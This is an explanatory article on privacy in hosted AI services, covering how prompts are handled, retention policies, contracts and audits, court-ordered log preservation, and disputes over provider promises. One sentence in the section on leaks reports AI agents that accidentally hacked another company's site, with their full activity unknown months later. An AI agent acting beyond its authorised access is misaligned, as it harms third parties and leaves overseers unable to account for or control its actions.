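# Provider Promises and Verifiable Privacy in Hosted AI Services

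## What happens to a prompt when it reaches a hosted AI service?

A hosted AI service, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI model that runs on someone else's servers and that people use over the internet. The company that offers the service is the provider, and the company that owns the machines is the cloud operator. Sometimes they are the same company, and sometimes the provider rents the machines. The prompt is whatever the user types or attaches. The service needs the prompt in readable form, called plaintext, to answer it, so the user's privacy depends on what the provider and the cloud operator do with text they can read. Most providers promise in their policies and contracts to limit what they do with it. Since 2024, a handful have built services with limits that outsiders can check for themselves, a property called verifiable privacy.

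Prompts often contain intimate information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that people "pour their heart out about their most sensitive medical issues" to ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). Suppose a patient photographs a new biopsy report and asks a chatbot what "atypical cells" means and how worried to be.

### From the phone to the provider's edge

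The patient's app first opens a connection protected by TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption used by web addresses that begin with "https". Proton, the Swiss company that runs the assistant Lumo, has published an unusually complete account of the route from there. The patient's internet provider, the backbone routers and the carrier that connects the data centre all pass along ciphertext, the scrambled form of the message. They can see that the patient is using a chatbot and roughly how much text goes back and forth, but they cannot read the question.

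TLS protects the prompt only as far as the machine that decrypts it. That machine is usually at the edge of the provider's network and is often a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests across many servers. It may belong to another company. OpenAI discloses that it uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to the dedicated American and European addresses of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. If the patient uses a hospital app built on one of those addresses, Cloudflare, which the patient has probably never thought about, handles the biopsy question before OpenAI does.

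An edge machine can also expose prompts by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's account of its own privacy-preserving cloud, gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of user requests wholesale during a troubleshooting session. Nobody meant to read users' questions about biopsies, but anyone with access to the log, including an intruder, can do so.

Past the edge, the provider may encrypt the traffic again on its internal network, but the patient can't tell whether it does. Proton says its Lumo app adds a second layer of encryption by encrypting each message under a fresh key, then encrypting that key so that only the server running the model can recover it. Load balancers, application servers and message queues forward the message without being able to decrypt it. This reduces the number of machines that hold plaintext, but Proton still operates the server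 that decrypts the message.

### Inside the machine that computes the answer

*OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a more private service, divides an ordinary one into a client on the user's device, a gateway that routes requests, and inference nodes, which run the trained model on plaintext to produce an answer. A program on the node's CPU, its main processor, splits the patient's question into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. It then starts the heavy arithmetic on the GPU, the processor that multiplies the large tables of numbers inside the model. Biderman, Narayan and Ré stress in *Mind the Trust Gap* that the CPU program handles the sensitive text, so protecting the GPU alone would leave the question exposed. Protecting only the CPU would also leave it exposed, so the encrypted product described in Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* has to cover both processors and the link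 between them.

The node also holds intermediate results for each token, stored as long lists of numbers in a key-value cache. Earlier research cited in *OpenPcc* showed that an attacker can reconstruct the prompt from these numbers if the server caches them unencrypted, even though a person could not read them. OpenAI says it may keep such data, encrypted, on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts.

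Several people could read the biopsy question at this stage. A provider that runs its own hardware controls the whole stack and can read everything on it. If the provider rents a virtual machine, a slice of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one, the cloud operator's administrators can examine its memory from outside. Apple notes that engineers who keep the service running can generally use "break-glass" access, a remote login with very high privileges, during an outage, and that a company can hardly limit what they do with it during use. An administrator who backs up a failing server may also copy user data unintentionally. Ransomware gangs go after administrators' passwords because of this access. Court orders are less of a concern here because this memory turns over quickly and an order more naturally reaches what the provider has stored.

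### What stays behind

Providers can keep quite a lot of data after answering a prompt. They commonly run prompts and answers through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as fraud or self-harm, to catch misuse. By default, OpenAI writes API traffic to abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain the prompt, the answer and the classifiers' results. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. According to an older trade-press summary, Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*, authorised employees and specialised outside contractors under confidentiality obligations can read such data. OpenAI also scans every submitted image for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image the classifier flags for a person to review, even where the customer has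 a contract for zero data retention (a commitment not to keep prompts and answers after processing).

Separately from the safety logs, the service may store the conversation so that the patient can return to it. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) write in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that assistants may collect chat logs and metadata such as timestamps, device type, language and region. For free and Plus ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI keeps the history indefinitely while the history setting is on and deletes a conversation within 30 days after the user removes it, according to *ChatGPT*, a guidance page from Defra, the British environment department.

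Deleting a conversation therefore starts the 30-day period for the visible history, but other copies follow different schedules. Abuse logs have their own retention period, and cached data on the GPU machines expires within a day. Files sent through the API remain until the hospital's software deletes them or they reach an expiry date. If the assistant looked something up through an outside company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to whatever it received. A court can also suspend deletion. Axios reported in August 2025 that a federal order from that May was forcing OpenAI to retain even temporary and deleted chats. While the order stood, a patient who deleted a conversation could no longer see it, but OpenAI still had the contents.

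### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Providers describe all of this as encrypted, which is true for two of the three states data can be in. Data is encrypted in transit, as it moves between machines, and at rest, while it is in storage. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies TLS 1.2 or higher for data in transit and AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key, for data at rest. Encryption at rest protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it does little against whoever holds the key, which is normally the provider unless the customer has arranged otherwise.

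Encryption in use would protect data while a processor is working on it, but ordinary services do not have it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that encryption "does nothing for data in use". Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that inference performs operations such as matrix multiplication on the input values and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and that these operations need direct access to the values. An ordinary cipher would turn the biopsy report into a string of random-looking bits, and multiplying those bits by the weights would produce only noise.

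The formal definition of a secure cipher shows why engineering cannot get around this with ordinary encryption. As Knodel and colleagues give it, a cipher is secure if someone who has only the ciphertext and knows the message's length cannot guess any function of the content noticeably better than by chance. A useful reply to the patient is a function of the content, so a server that could produce a readable reply from the ciphertext alone would have broken the cipher.

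Two ways remain to keep the operator from reading the prompt. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the server compute an encrypted answer without being able to read it, but this is still too slow for large models. Alternatively, the server can decrypt the prompt only inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates and encrypts a running program so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

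### Why end-to-end encryption works for messages

The operators of Signal and WhatsApp cannot read their users' messages, and it is natural to ask for the same from a chatbot. These services use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. The sender's phone encrypts the message, the company's server passes on ciphertext, and the recipient's phone decrypts it. According to Knodel and colleagues, the message is unreadable to an eavesdropper on the network, an employee of the platform, a hacker who has broken into the platform, and a stranger who receives it by mistake.

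The cryptographer Matthew Green (2025), in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, describes end-to-end encrypted messaging systems as massive engineering efforts that were still "relatively simple" because no server needed to process any of the data. A messaging server needs a message's destination but not its contents. Apple similarly says that services such as iMessage can assure privacy partly because their design prevents the server from computing on the content.

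A patient who uses a chatbot is writing to the server. Axios observes that the provider is often an endpoint itself, so end-to-end encryption still delivers the biopsy question to the party the patient hoped to exclude. Features such as long-term memory make this harder, because they also need access to past conversations. Proton concedes that its own arrangement, with the patient at one end and the model at the other, falls outside the usual definition of end-to-end encryption, and it avoids the term for that part of the system. It does use the term for Lumo's stored history, where the user is at both ends. The app encrypts finished conversations with keys that only the user's password unlocks. This prevents Proton's staff from reading last month's question, but it can't protect a question while the model is answering it.

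Green writes that this has usually forced designers to choose between two options. They can send plaintext to a server, which brings back the exposure that end-to-end encryption removed, or they can do all the work on the user's device. If the patient's phone runs the model, the biopsy report stays on the phone. But phones, especially cheap ones, have limited memory, battery and processing power, so the patient would have to use a weaker model.

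### Whom the protection is against, and what it relies on

Whether the patient's prompt is safe depends on whom the patient wants to keep out. Security engineers describe this in a threat model, which lists the attackers a system has to withstand and their powers. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gives the classic threat model for internet protocols, in which the computers at both ends have not been compromised and the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between them. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) warns that this model may no longer entirely match reality. The mismatch is clear for a chatbot, because TLS protects the prompt very well against an attacker on the network, but the patient is worried about the provider's computers at one end.

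Designers of private AI services therefore assume different attackers. *OpenPcc* assumes a malicious cloud operator and a malicious administrator at the provider, both with privileged access to all the infrastructure. Biderman and colleagues distrust the cloud operator and whoever runs the data centre, but trust the user's device and the chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD. They admit that their demonstration did not meet this standard. It ran on a Microsoft Azure virtual machine with closed-source code, so its users had to trust Azure.

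Azure had become part of the trusted computing base there. The notes for CS 161, a computer security course at Berkeley, define this as the portion of a system that must operate correctly for its security goals to hold. Everything outside it can misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating those goals. "Trusted" here means that the system depends on the component, whether or not the component deserves trust.

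If the goal is that no one at the provider or the cloud operator reads the patient's question, an ordinary service has a very large trusted computing base. It includes the load balancer and the company that runs it, the logging code, the classifiers, the operating system, the software that manages the virtual machines, and in effect every administrator who can log in. It also changes with each software release.

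### Three kinds of assurance

Quite different kinds of assurance can support the claim "We don't read your conversations." The weakest is a promise, where people at the company could read the conversations but the company commits that they won't. Zero data retention is a promise of this kind, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls it "a clear promise". Promises have legal and commercial weight, but they can fail without bad faith. In another of Apple's examples, a new software version starts logging sensitive data by mistake, and no outside researcher can notice.

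A technical restriction that the provider controls goes further. The provider claims that staff cannot read prompts because passwords, permissions or keys prevent it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes such a system for business customers of its most capable models: by default no employee can read the retained conversations, a small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. This protects against a curious employee, and probably against many intruders. But the company still controls the restriction, so it can change the conditions for access, or a court can order it to.

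Giving the key to the customer strengthens the restriction. OpenAI is developing storage where its staff have no copy of the key. The model still needs plaintext to answer, though, and the customer still relies on OpenAI's account of what its software does at that point. Outsiders usually have trouble confirming such accounts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge this problem for limits on operators' access in general, and point to Amazon's cloud, where a third party reviewed the design. Such a review helps, but most customers must then trust the reviewer about a system they still cannot examine.

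The remaining kind is a restriction that outsiders can check, which verifiable privacy requires. Apple notes that a guarantee can be technically enforceable even when researchers lack the access they would need to verify it. To verify it, researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the machines answering real users run that same software. They can confirm this through remote attestation, in which a chip provides a signed statement about which software it is running.

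How much checking is enough is debatable. *OpenPcc* treats encryption and deletion as only "policy claims" until an outsider can rebuild the running program from its source code and get an exact match. Apple's service partly meets this standard. Researchers can examine the programs Apple publishes and confirm that its servers run them, but outsiders can't rebuild all of the software because Apple has released only some of the source code.

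## What do providers promise, and what stands behind the promise?

Most people who use a hosted AI service can rely only on the provider's promise, which varies by type of account. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep broad rights over what individuals type into their chatbots. They make stronger promises to companies that pay for workplace accounts or build on the API, and some of those companies can get zero data retention.

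### Consumer accounts

If the patient with the biopsy report uses a personal ChatGPT account, the ordinary terms allow people to read the question. OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers open consumer conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or fix faults, handle legal matters, and improve its models. Users can opt out only of model improvement, which is also the broadest reason because it allows a reviewer to open a chat when nothing has gone wrong.

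*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes this work using leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) indicates its scale. OpenAI's policy permits such reading unless the user has opted out, and the company asks people not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used".

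Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a similar warning. Reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside company. This removes the account name, but a photographed biopsy report probably still shows the patient's name.

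According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a small number of staff who work on training can access the chats used for training, after software removes the link to the user's ID. Anthropic also plans to filter or obscure sensitive details, but still advises users to think carefully before sharing health records.

The retention periods below come from the OpenAI and Google notices and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

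| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of chats to improve models | Unless the user opts out | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Unless the user opts out |
| After the user deletes a chat | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Temporary or private chats | Up to 30 days; no training | 72 hours; no training | No training |
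| Longer storage | For security or legal reasons, or after OpenAI has cut the link to the account | For security, abuse prevention or legal reasons | Up to 5 years for training data; after a safety flag, 2 years for the chat and 7 for its safety scores |

A provider may still review or use some chats after a user opts out of training. Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from using future chats to improve its models, but Google can still send those chats to human reviewers to protect itself, its users or the public. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes a similar exception in Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets Anthropic use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content even after the user has opted out of training.

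Sending feedback can also override a user's privacy choice. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback about one bad answer, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, lets trained teams review them, and keeps the reviewed material for up to three years. Anthropic keeps data connected with feedback for five years.

### Business accounts and the API

OpenAI does not train on business or API data by default, and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, the part of its business contract that covers personal data, limits processing to providing and maintaining the service. Business terms also allow staff to read conversations for fewer reasons. According to Usercentrics, a privacy-software company, authorised OpenAI employees may open a ChatGPT Enterprise conversation only to resolve an incident, to recover the conversation with the user's explicit permission, or where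 the law requires it. OpenAI's API terms, as captured by ConductAtlas in July 2026, are looser and say employees may have access for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance.

Providers don't necessarily delete business data sooner than data from personal accounts. Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise conversations indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. On the API, it deletes prompts and answers within 30 days by default, but a safety flag triggers the same two-year and seven-year retention periods as on a personal account, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* On a work or school Gemini account, the employer's administrator controls the activity settings, and Google warns that employees may not be able to see how long it keeps their chats.

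Anthropic makes its firmest statement about people reading conversations to organisations that had zero data retention and now want its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. It tells them, "By default, no Anthropic personnel can read your retained conversations." Approved reviewers can still open some of them, such as flagged ones, through the controlled path described earlier. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. The statement does not cover the patient's personal Claude account.

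Every provider also makes exceptions for the law. Child sexual abuse material is unusual because the provider must report it without waiting for a court order. OpenAI says the law obliges it and other frontier providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which is why even zero data retention does not cover flagged images. If the classifier wrongly flags a medical photograph of a child, an employee or contractor may look at it.

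### Zero data retention

Under Anthropic's standard zero data retention terms, described in *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest after the API response is returned". OpenAI defines its version through changes to particular systems. It excludes customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs, apart from the image exception, and treats the setting that saves a response as off, even if the customer's software turns it on. Both companies offer these terms only to organisations they approve.

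Zero data retention is valuable because once a copy is gone, no thief, curious employee or court can get it. But it covers only some functions of the API. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk for later processing, for 29 days, and data from its code-execution tool for up to 30. It warns developers not to expect the API to block uncovered functions. A hospital's programmer could use code execution to chart a patient's blood results and see no error message saying that zero data retention doesn't apply. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data covered by HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, the API does reject most requests that use an uncovered function.

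Zero data retention has exceptions even for the functions it covers. Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, and it keeps safety classifier results whether or not it flags the session. Since June 2026, it has also generally required 30-day retention for Covered Models.

The definition applies only after the server has returned the answer, so it doesn't protect the plaintext in the server's memory while the model is working. Customers also can't observe the deletion. Anthropic tells them to confirm their status by checking the retention period in their account settings, but this shows only which rule Anthropic has applied to the account, not whether a debugging tool has saved a copy. Customers can't tell from the answer either, because the server sends the same one whether it keeps or deletes the prompt.

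### Contracts and regulators

Suppose an engineer at the provider copies a hospital's prompts out of curiosity. The hospital's contract probably forbids this. Anthropic, for example, promises in its addendum to bind everyone it authorises to a duty of confidentiality, to take responsibility for its subcontractors within the contract's liability limits, and to report a security breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it. If nobody at Anthropic notices the copying, the 48 hours never start. A contract may deter the company from being careless, but it mainly punishes a breach afterwards, and only if the hospital learns of it.

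The compensation may also be small. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is less. A contract can itself authorise retention. The addendum, for example, allows Anthropic to keep data after the agreement ends if it needs the data to combat harmful use.

Regulators can impose larger penalties. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose privacy statements deceive consumers. These agencies can also demand internal records, which sometimes lets them detect a breach themselves. But they can't watch every provider all the time, and they often start investigating after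 a complaint or a news report.

European law also requires companies to tell people what happens to their data. Discussing OpenAI's contractors, Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that this duty falls on the company that collects the data. By that reasoning, OpenAI would have to tell ChatGPT users about the reviewers, whoever employs them. But the patient would only learn that human review happens, since a company can disclose it clearly and still continue it.

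### Audits, logs and keys

Business customers usually also ask for an outside audit. The most common is SOC 2, a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants under which an independent accounting firm reports on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls at one moment. A Type 2 report, the kind OpenAI cites, also covers how well they worked over a period, typically several months to a year. The company chooses which systems the audit covers. Security is always among the criteria, while confidentiality and privacy are optional. OpenAI says its audit confirmed controls for security and confidentiality.

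Auditors mostly test samples. Anthropic, for instance, promises to revoke privileged access promptly when an employee leaves. An auditor can pick some former employees and compare their last day with the day their access ended. The auditor can also check whether managers carried out the access reviews the company describes. An audit does not normally involve following individual prompts through the system or searching every server for stray copies, and it can't cover software installed afterward. It might reveal that the curious engineer had permissions the job didn't need, if that engineer was in the sample. An audit prevents such access mostly indirectly, because a company that expects another audit has a reason to keep its controls working.

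Anthropic's customers can request the audit report under confidentiality terms. They can also conduct their own audit, but they normally pay for it, must agree on its scope with Anthropic, and can do it only once every 12 months unless a regulator requires another or there are signs of a violation. A large bank might use this right, but a small clinic probably couldn't afford to, and a patient with a personal account has no contract that grants these rights.

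Access logs give more direct evidence of what the engineer actually does. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to consumer content. Anthropic offers some business customers logs of access to their data. Such logs can expose improper reading and may discourage it, if someone examines them and the engineer uses a route that the system records. If a server has accidentally written prompts to an ordinary troubleshooting file, opening that file may leave no entry in the access log. Even if the log is tamper-proof, customers depend on Anthropic to ensure that it covers every route to their data.

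Customer-managed keys can prevent access to stored data. The customer usually holds a master key in a separate key service and allows the provider's software to use it. If the customer withdraws permission, the provider can no longer read the stored conversations. The key service may also record each use, which would help the customer notice an unexpected increase in decryption. Wells Fargo's security chief says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the bank plans to go further and keep the logs for Anthropic's safety monitoring in its own environment under its own keys. But an engineer who can read the server's memory while the model is answering can see the conversation without the customer's key.

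### The case for trusting a large provider

Many companies know all this and sign anyway, for good reasons. A commenter who had worked for banks testing AI gave several in the discussion under Tanya's *Launch HN*, the May 2025 announcement of Tinfoil, a start-up that sells verifiably private AI. Banks already trust Microsoft, Amazon and Google with their websites, identity services and data processing, and the commenter had never heard of any of them breaking its privacy policy. The commenter saw little sense in singling out the model for special protection. The bank's developers also had more urgent problems, such as software libraries with known vulnerabilities, and moving to a start-up would bring its own security risks and weaker models.

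A large cloud operator has a financial incentive not to read its customers' data in secret. It earns money from thousands of businesses that would reconsider their contracts if it did, and hardly any customer's prompts could be worth as much as those contracts. It can also hire more security specialists than most of its customers can. A company that already stores its records with the operator may add very little risk by sending it prompts about those records.

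Another commenter, who claimed to have been chief technology officer of the world's largest bank, replied that many global banks design their systems assuming the cloud operator is hostile. According to this commenter, operators would like regulators to let banks simply adopt the operators' own controls, but the regulators have refused. The commenter also mentioned Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange where criminals obtained customer data by bribing support workers. The two commenters disagree about what banks do, and both offer only personal experience. But the Coinbase case shows a gap in the argument from incentives, because a worker who takes a bribe doesn't bear the company's loss of reputation.

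The comparison with cloud storage has limits too. A bank can encrypt many of its files before sending them to a cloud operator, but an ordinary AI service needs to read the prompt. AI providers also examine prompts as part of their normal business and send some to human reviewers. Fear of scandal may well stop a provider from reading conversations in secret, but it does much less to prevent reading that the published policy allows, and consumer policies allow a good deal. Decades of experience with cloud operators reassure the banks, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been selling access to their models for only a few years.

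## How well have the promises held?

Several disputes have already tested these promises. Proven cases of staff secretly reading conversations are rare. There is much better evidence that courts have overridden promises and that providers have changed their terms, partly because both happen in public.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They allege that its models reproduce their articles word for word, and ChatGPT's logs might show how often this happens. But OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, so keeping that promise meant destroying possible evidence. The deletions first came up in court in January 2025, according to magistrate judge Ona Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025). The news organisations argued that people who had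 used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were likely to delete the conversation afterwards, as Ars Technica reported in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, until further order of the court, and three days later refused to reconsider. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the order covered temporary chats and the API output of paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

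OpenAI fought the order from the start, complaining in a letter to Wang on 14 May that she was requiring it to disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people (OpenAI, 2025). At a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to reassure users that their data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In its formal objection of 3 June, filed in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and argued that nothing in the court record justified it.

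On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyrights, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Ars Technica reported that Stein also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for a legal process.

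Stein was right about the wording, since OpenAI's promise to delete has an exception for legal reasons. But a user who noticed the exception would probably have imagined a court asking for their own chats. This order covered millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit and were not individually suspected of wrongdoing.

In October 2025 Wang approved a joint request to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats, effective 26 September. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule but still had to keep what it had already saved. It had told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. The order overrode OpenAI's ordinary promise of deletion, but zero data retention held because OpenAI had no logs to preserve for those API customers.

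### Twenty million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to read what users had written. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and the dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI proposed to search for the conversations that involved the news organisations, but Wang rejected this and required OpenAI to produce all 20 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

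She issued that order on 7 November 2025 and refused in December to reconsider it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she thought OpenAI had not shown how the order put users' privacy at risk. OpenAI would de-identify the logs by removing details that pointed to particular people, and a protective order limited what the news organisations could do with them. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as writing that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents".

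These safeguards reduce the harm. Lawyers looking for copied news articles have little interest in a user's biopsy results, and they aren't allowed to publish what they find. But people can reveal who they are in ways that software can miss, for example by mentioning a rare diagnosis and the small town where they teach. Some users also don't want a stranger to read their conversations, even one who can't identify them. Stein's ruling gave those users no way to keep their chats out of the sample.

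### Anthropic's new retention rule

A provider can also change the promise itself. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. This applied even to customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect attacks spread across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which the company called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" and acknowledged "real risks to our business success".

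Anthropic announced the rule and applied it to new models, so it did not secretly keep anything it had agreed to delete. A customer that cared most about zero retention could stay with an older model. But AI companies replace their best models within months, so that choice quickly becomes less attractive. A hospital might spend a year getting its lawyers to approve a service because of zero data retention, then learn that the approval doesn't cover the model its doctors want.

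Some large customers reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models or set conditions on it. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) summarises a report published on 14 September 2026 by the technology news site The Information. According to that report, Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and relied on its own Nemotron models for internal work. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer the models through its own products.

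The evidence for this comes from unnamed sources, and none of the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. Still, Palantir's reported demand makes sense after the June change, because an irrevocable guarantee would stop Anthropic from withdrawing zero retention when it released the next model.

Besides the 30-day retention rule, the companies worried that Anthropic or OpenAI might learn from their intellectual property. Neither the reported restrictions nor the retention rule is evidence that this happened. Both providers exclude business data from training by default, but they collect metadata, such as how customers use the products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that it is hard to establish exactly what that metadata contains. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises the metadata, and OpenAI says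 it uses the metadata only to understand how people use its services.

Anthropic later conceded part of the argument when it released Fable 5.1 and let business customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts under their own retention policies. According to The Stack, Anthropic said that many companies, especially in regulated industries, had "found it difficult to use models with data retention". The companies that objected had enough money at stake to get a new arrangement within months, but a patient with a personal account would have had much less influence.

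### Contractors and leaks

Human review can surprise users even when the terms allow it. OpenAI's policy permits the contractors' work that Cox described in the report on Project Lily, so the company broke no promise by arranging it. Users could learn from the policy that such review might happen, but they learned what it involved only through a leak.

Accidents can expose conversations that no one set out to read. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch cached user data over shared connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection, and the next user's request might pick it up. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in someone else's history. The same bug may have exposed payment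 details, such as names and email addresses, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and notified the affected subscribers. Its staff had not tried to look at users' data, and no policy about who may read chats could have prevented the mistake. The accident was unusually easy to notice because users saw unfamiliar chat titles.

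A more recent case shows that a provider can struggle to establish the facts even with access to its own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026), citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that two months later OpenAI was still working out the full scope of what the agents had done. It also reported that a leak of user data had emerged.

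### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most puzzling case concerns two mathematicians who had used OpenAI's tools on unpublished work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that a smooth flow could, resolving one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems.

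Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. They had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August, according to Willison (2026). Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into Codex. When he asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them, they told him that it did not look up user data. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a statement in which he wrote that he asked again about training and got no answer. He added that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the data.

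OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's version. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, so they set their new model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later, roughly 10,000 agents working together had the proof. OpenAI said that neither the researchers nor the agents had seen the pair's work before publication and that "no specific user data was accessed". But it said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

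OpenAI described two ways the drafts could have helped. Someone, or one of the agents, could have looked them up while working on the problem, which OpenAI denied had happened. Or the company could have trained a model on them earlier, which would have made it slightly better at this kind of mathematics. OpenAI left that second possibility open on 8 September. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine, it told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

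The second statement is much stronger. It covers two months, which include the August breakthrough but not most of the year in which the pair developed their ideas. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, although Alpöge was working on the same project. The statement may be entirely true, but an outsider would need OpenAI's training records to check it.

The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The timing looks suspicious, and both sides worked on flows pushed by a smooth external force. But OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which include such a force, so some agents would have tried that approach anyway. Its agents also solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, with no external force, whereas the mathematicians' Euler result used one. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed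 by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as writing, "Now that we can see their work, the approaches appear to be different."

Willison suggests an explanation that doesn't involve private data. A rumour that someone has solved a problem may be enough to persuade a company to spend millions of dollars on it. OpenAI admits that a rumour prompted its effort. This would explain the timing, although earlier training could still have helped.

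Buckmaster could not prove that OpenAI had used his drafts, because he knew what he had typed but could not trace it through OpenAI's systems. Comparing the finished proofs would not be enough. A model can learn from a draft without repeating it, and two proofs can resemble each other because both build on the same published research.

It was hard for OpenAI to prove that it hadn't trained the model on the drafts, because it would have had to show that neither the drafts nor anything derived from them was in any of the training data. De-identification is meant to protect users, but it probably makes this harder. Once the company has cut the link between a chat and an account, it may no longer be able to tell users whether their work ended up in the training data.

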